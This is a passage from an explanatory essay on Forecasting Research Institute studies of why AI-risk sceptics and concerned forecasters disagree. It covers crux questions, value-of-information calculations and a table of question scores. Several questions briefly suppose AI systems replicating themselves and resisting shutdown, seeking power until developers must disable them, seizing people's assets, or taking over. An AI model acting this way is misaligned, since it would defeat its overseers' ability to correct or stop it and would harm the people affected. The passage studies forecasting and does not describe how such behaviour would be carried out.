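Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every concerned participant and calculated how much the answer to each question should reduce their disagreement. The question about replication and shutdown had the largest expected reduction. For the median pair, who put the risk at 0.2% and 22.9%, the published reduction is 5.35%, or 1.2 points out of 22.7.

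That percentage is on a logarithmic scale. In percentage points, the gap would grow to about 30 after a yes and shrink to about 19 after a no. Weighting these by the pair's combined 22% probability of a yes gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, a reduction of 1.0. On either scale, the answer would be expected to leave nearly all the disagreement in place. Most of the expected convergence comes from the concerned group lowering its risk estimate if evaluators don't find the capabilities by the end of 2030.

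The question that would best close the gap between the groups may not change any decision. Suppose the median member of each group is considering the same precaution, which is worth taking above a risk of 8%. The sceptic would skip it and the concerned participant would take it, whatever evaluators found about replication. The alignment researchers' estimates would matter more. If those estimates halved, the concerned participant's risk would fall to 6%, and dropping the precaution would save 1 unit. With a 20% chance of this, learning the estimates is worth 0.2 units. Learning them would also widen the expected disagreement between the groups, because the median sceptic wouldn't update on them at all.

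One sceptic argued that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%. For a policymaker who agrees, closing most of the gap between those two estimates would not change the decision.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about what happens after powerful AI arrives. Both groups gave it about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. They differed over how long AI would take to far surpass humans in every relevant domain, how often its goals would endanger humanity, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. This fits Froolow's finding that containment best separated low forecasts from high ones. The groups were much closer on the chance of a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, with medians of 30% for sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

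### The conditional trees

In FRI's other study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for a better way to write such questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee described a branching series of events that would substantially change their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100, with each event at least 10% likely given the earlier outcomes in the tree. Extinction here meant a population below 5,000, with AI as a proximate cause. The team turned the events into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how each answer would change their own forecasts.

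The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms.

| Question | Resolves by | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response? | 2050 | 6.3% |
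| Do AI systems take rights or assets from a large part of a country's population? | 2030 | 3.6% |
| Does revenue from deep learning reach a set level? | 2030 | 1.7% |
| Do developers have to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power? | 2050 | 1.6% |
| Are extinction-level pathogens feasible? | 2030 | 1.4% |
| Best question from the platforms | – | 0.3% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, which don't try to choose questions that predict extinction. The scores are also means over eight people, so one person with a large expected update can raise them a lot, and they shouldn't be compared with the medians from the adversarial collaboration. The scores also don't measure how much of the gap between sceptics and experts an answer would close, because two people can both learn a lot from an answer and disagree more afterwards.

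The superforecasters favoured questions about concrete harm, whereas experts gave more weight to questions about advanced capabilities and successful alignment. McCaslin and colleagues call this weak evidence because the samples were small, but the adversarial collaboration found a similar pattern. Its sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations, while the concerned group's top questions were largely about alignment.

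### Whether a question that moves forecasters also drives the risk

A high score shows that forecasters treat an answer as evidence, not that the event causes or prevents catastrophe. Most participants in the adversarial collaboration seem to have considered everything that a "yes" would imply about the world in 2030. A strict new AI law might reduce the risk and still raise a forecast, because governments might pass such a law only after something alarming had happened. The top questions for both groups were about people they trusted changing their minds, but persuading alignment researchers to lower their estimates would not make AI safer.

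A question's usefulness also depends on which outcome is being estimated. Whether a technology capable of killing everyone will exist is a good question for estimating the risk of extinction, but it is less relevant to loss of control, which could happen without such a technology. One concerned participant lowered their estimate partly because they had come to give more weight to AI taking over without causing extinction.

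People may also misjudge how they will update. In quick forecasts, the median concerned participant said that two AI incidents with large and growing death tolls would raise their risk estimate to 37%. After the group spent about an hour on a version of the same question, the median was 17%, below their starting estimate. Concerned participants also expected most policy cruxes to matter little, yet several lowered their forecasts during the project because of growing interest in regulation. The group was small, but these examples are the best available test of predicted updates.

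Some apparent disagreements may come from the wording of the question. When forecasters are asked what it would mean if an AI resisted shutdown, a worried one may picture a system defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a harmless technicality. They could give very different answers now and still react the same way to the actual event.

The rankings are also uncertain. When Rosenberg and colleagues resampled their participants, the concerned group's questions about growth and alignment researchers stayed near the top. The order of most of the sceptics' questions was largely noise, although their top question ranked above each of the others in about three quarters of the samples.

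The study also didn't measure how people would react to several answers together. Its conclusion that the short-term questions it examined don't explain most of the disagreement rests on evidence about one question at a time. As the example of the expensive precaution showed, answers that are worthless separately can be valuable together. Several bad signs by 2030 might move a sceptic much further than the separate scores suggest. The combined effect could also be smaller than the sum of the separate effects, since many of the questions are likely to share causes.

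*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* raises a different objection, that people may disagree because they break the world down in different ways, which a shared list of questions can miss. It suggests putting your own probabilities into another person's model. Participants also noticed this problem, and one observed that sceptics tend to multiply the steps needed for extinction, while concerned people multiply the steps needed for survival. *Why They Disagree*, a December 2025 working paper about debates on a podcast, sorts the disagreement into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Forecasting questions mainly suit the factual ones.

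The direct test is to ask the same forecasters again once the answers are known. Most of the questions from the adversarial collaboration and the nearer-term tree questions run to 2030. Some could resolve "yes" earlier, but as of October 2026 there seem to be no published resolutions for the leading ones and no published study of whether participants updated as they predicted. McCaslin and colleagues propose such a study from 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast four of the most informative questions, separately and in combination with extinction.

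The evidence from 2025 is less direct. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars in adversarial collaborations said beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated, so FRI's small shifts are not very unusual. According to a secondary source, the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up to FRI's earlier tournament found that both experts and superforecasters had badly underestimated near-term AI progress, with superforecasters giving only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that then occurred. If so, the 2023 probabilities of a "yes" may need revising too, which would change the scores even if nobody changed their mind about what each answer would mean.

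Forecasters can check some of the updates they expect against their current estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because those cases alone would push the current estimate above 0.1%. During the project, one sceptic realised they had perhaps a 50% chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. They decided the forecast was too low and proposed raising it tenfold.
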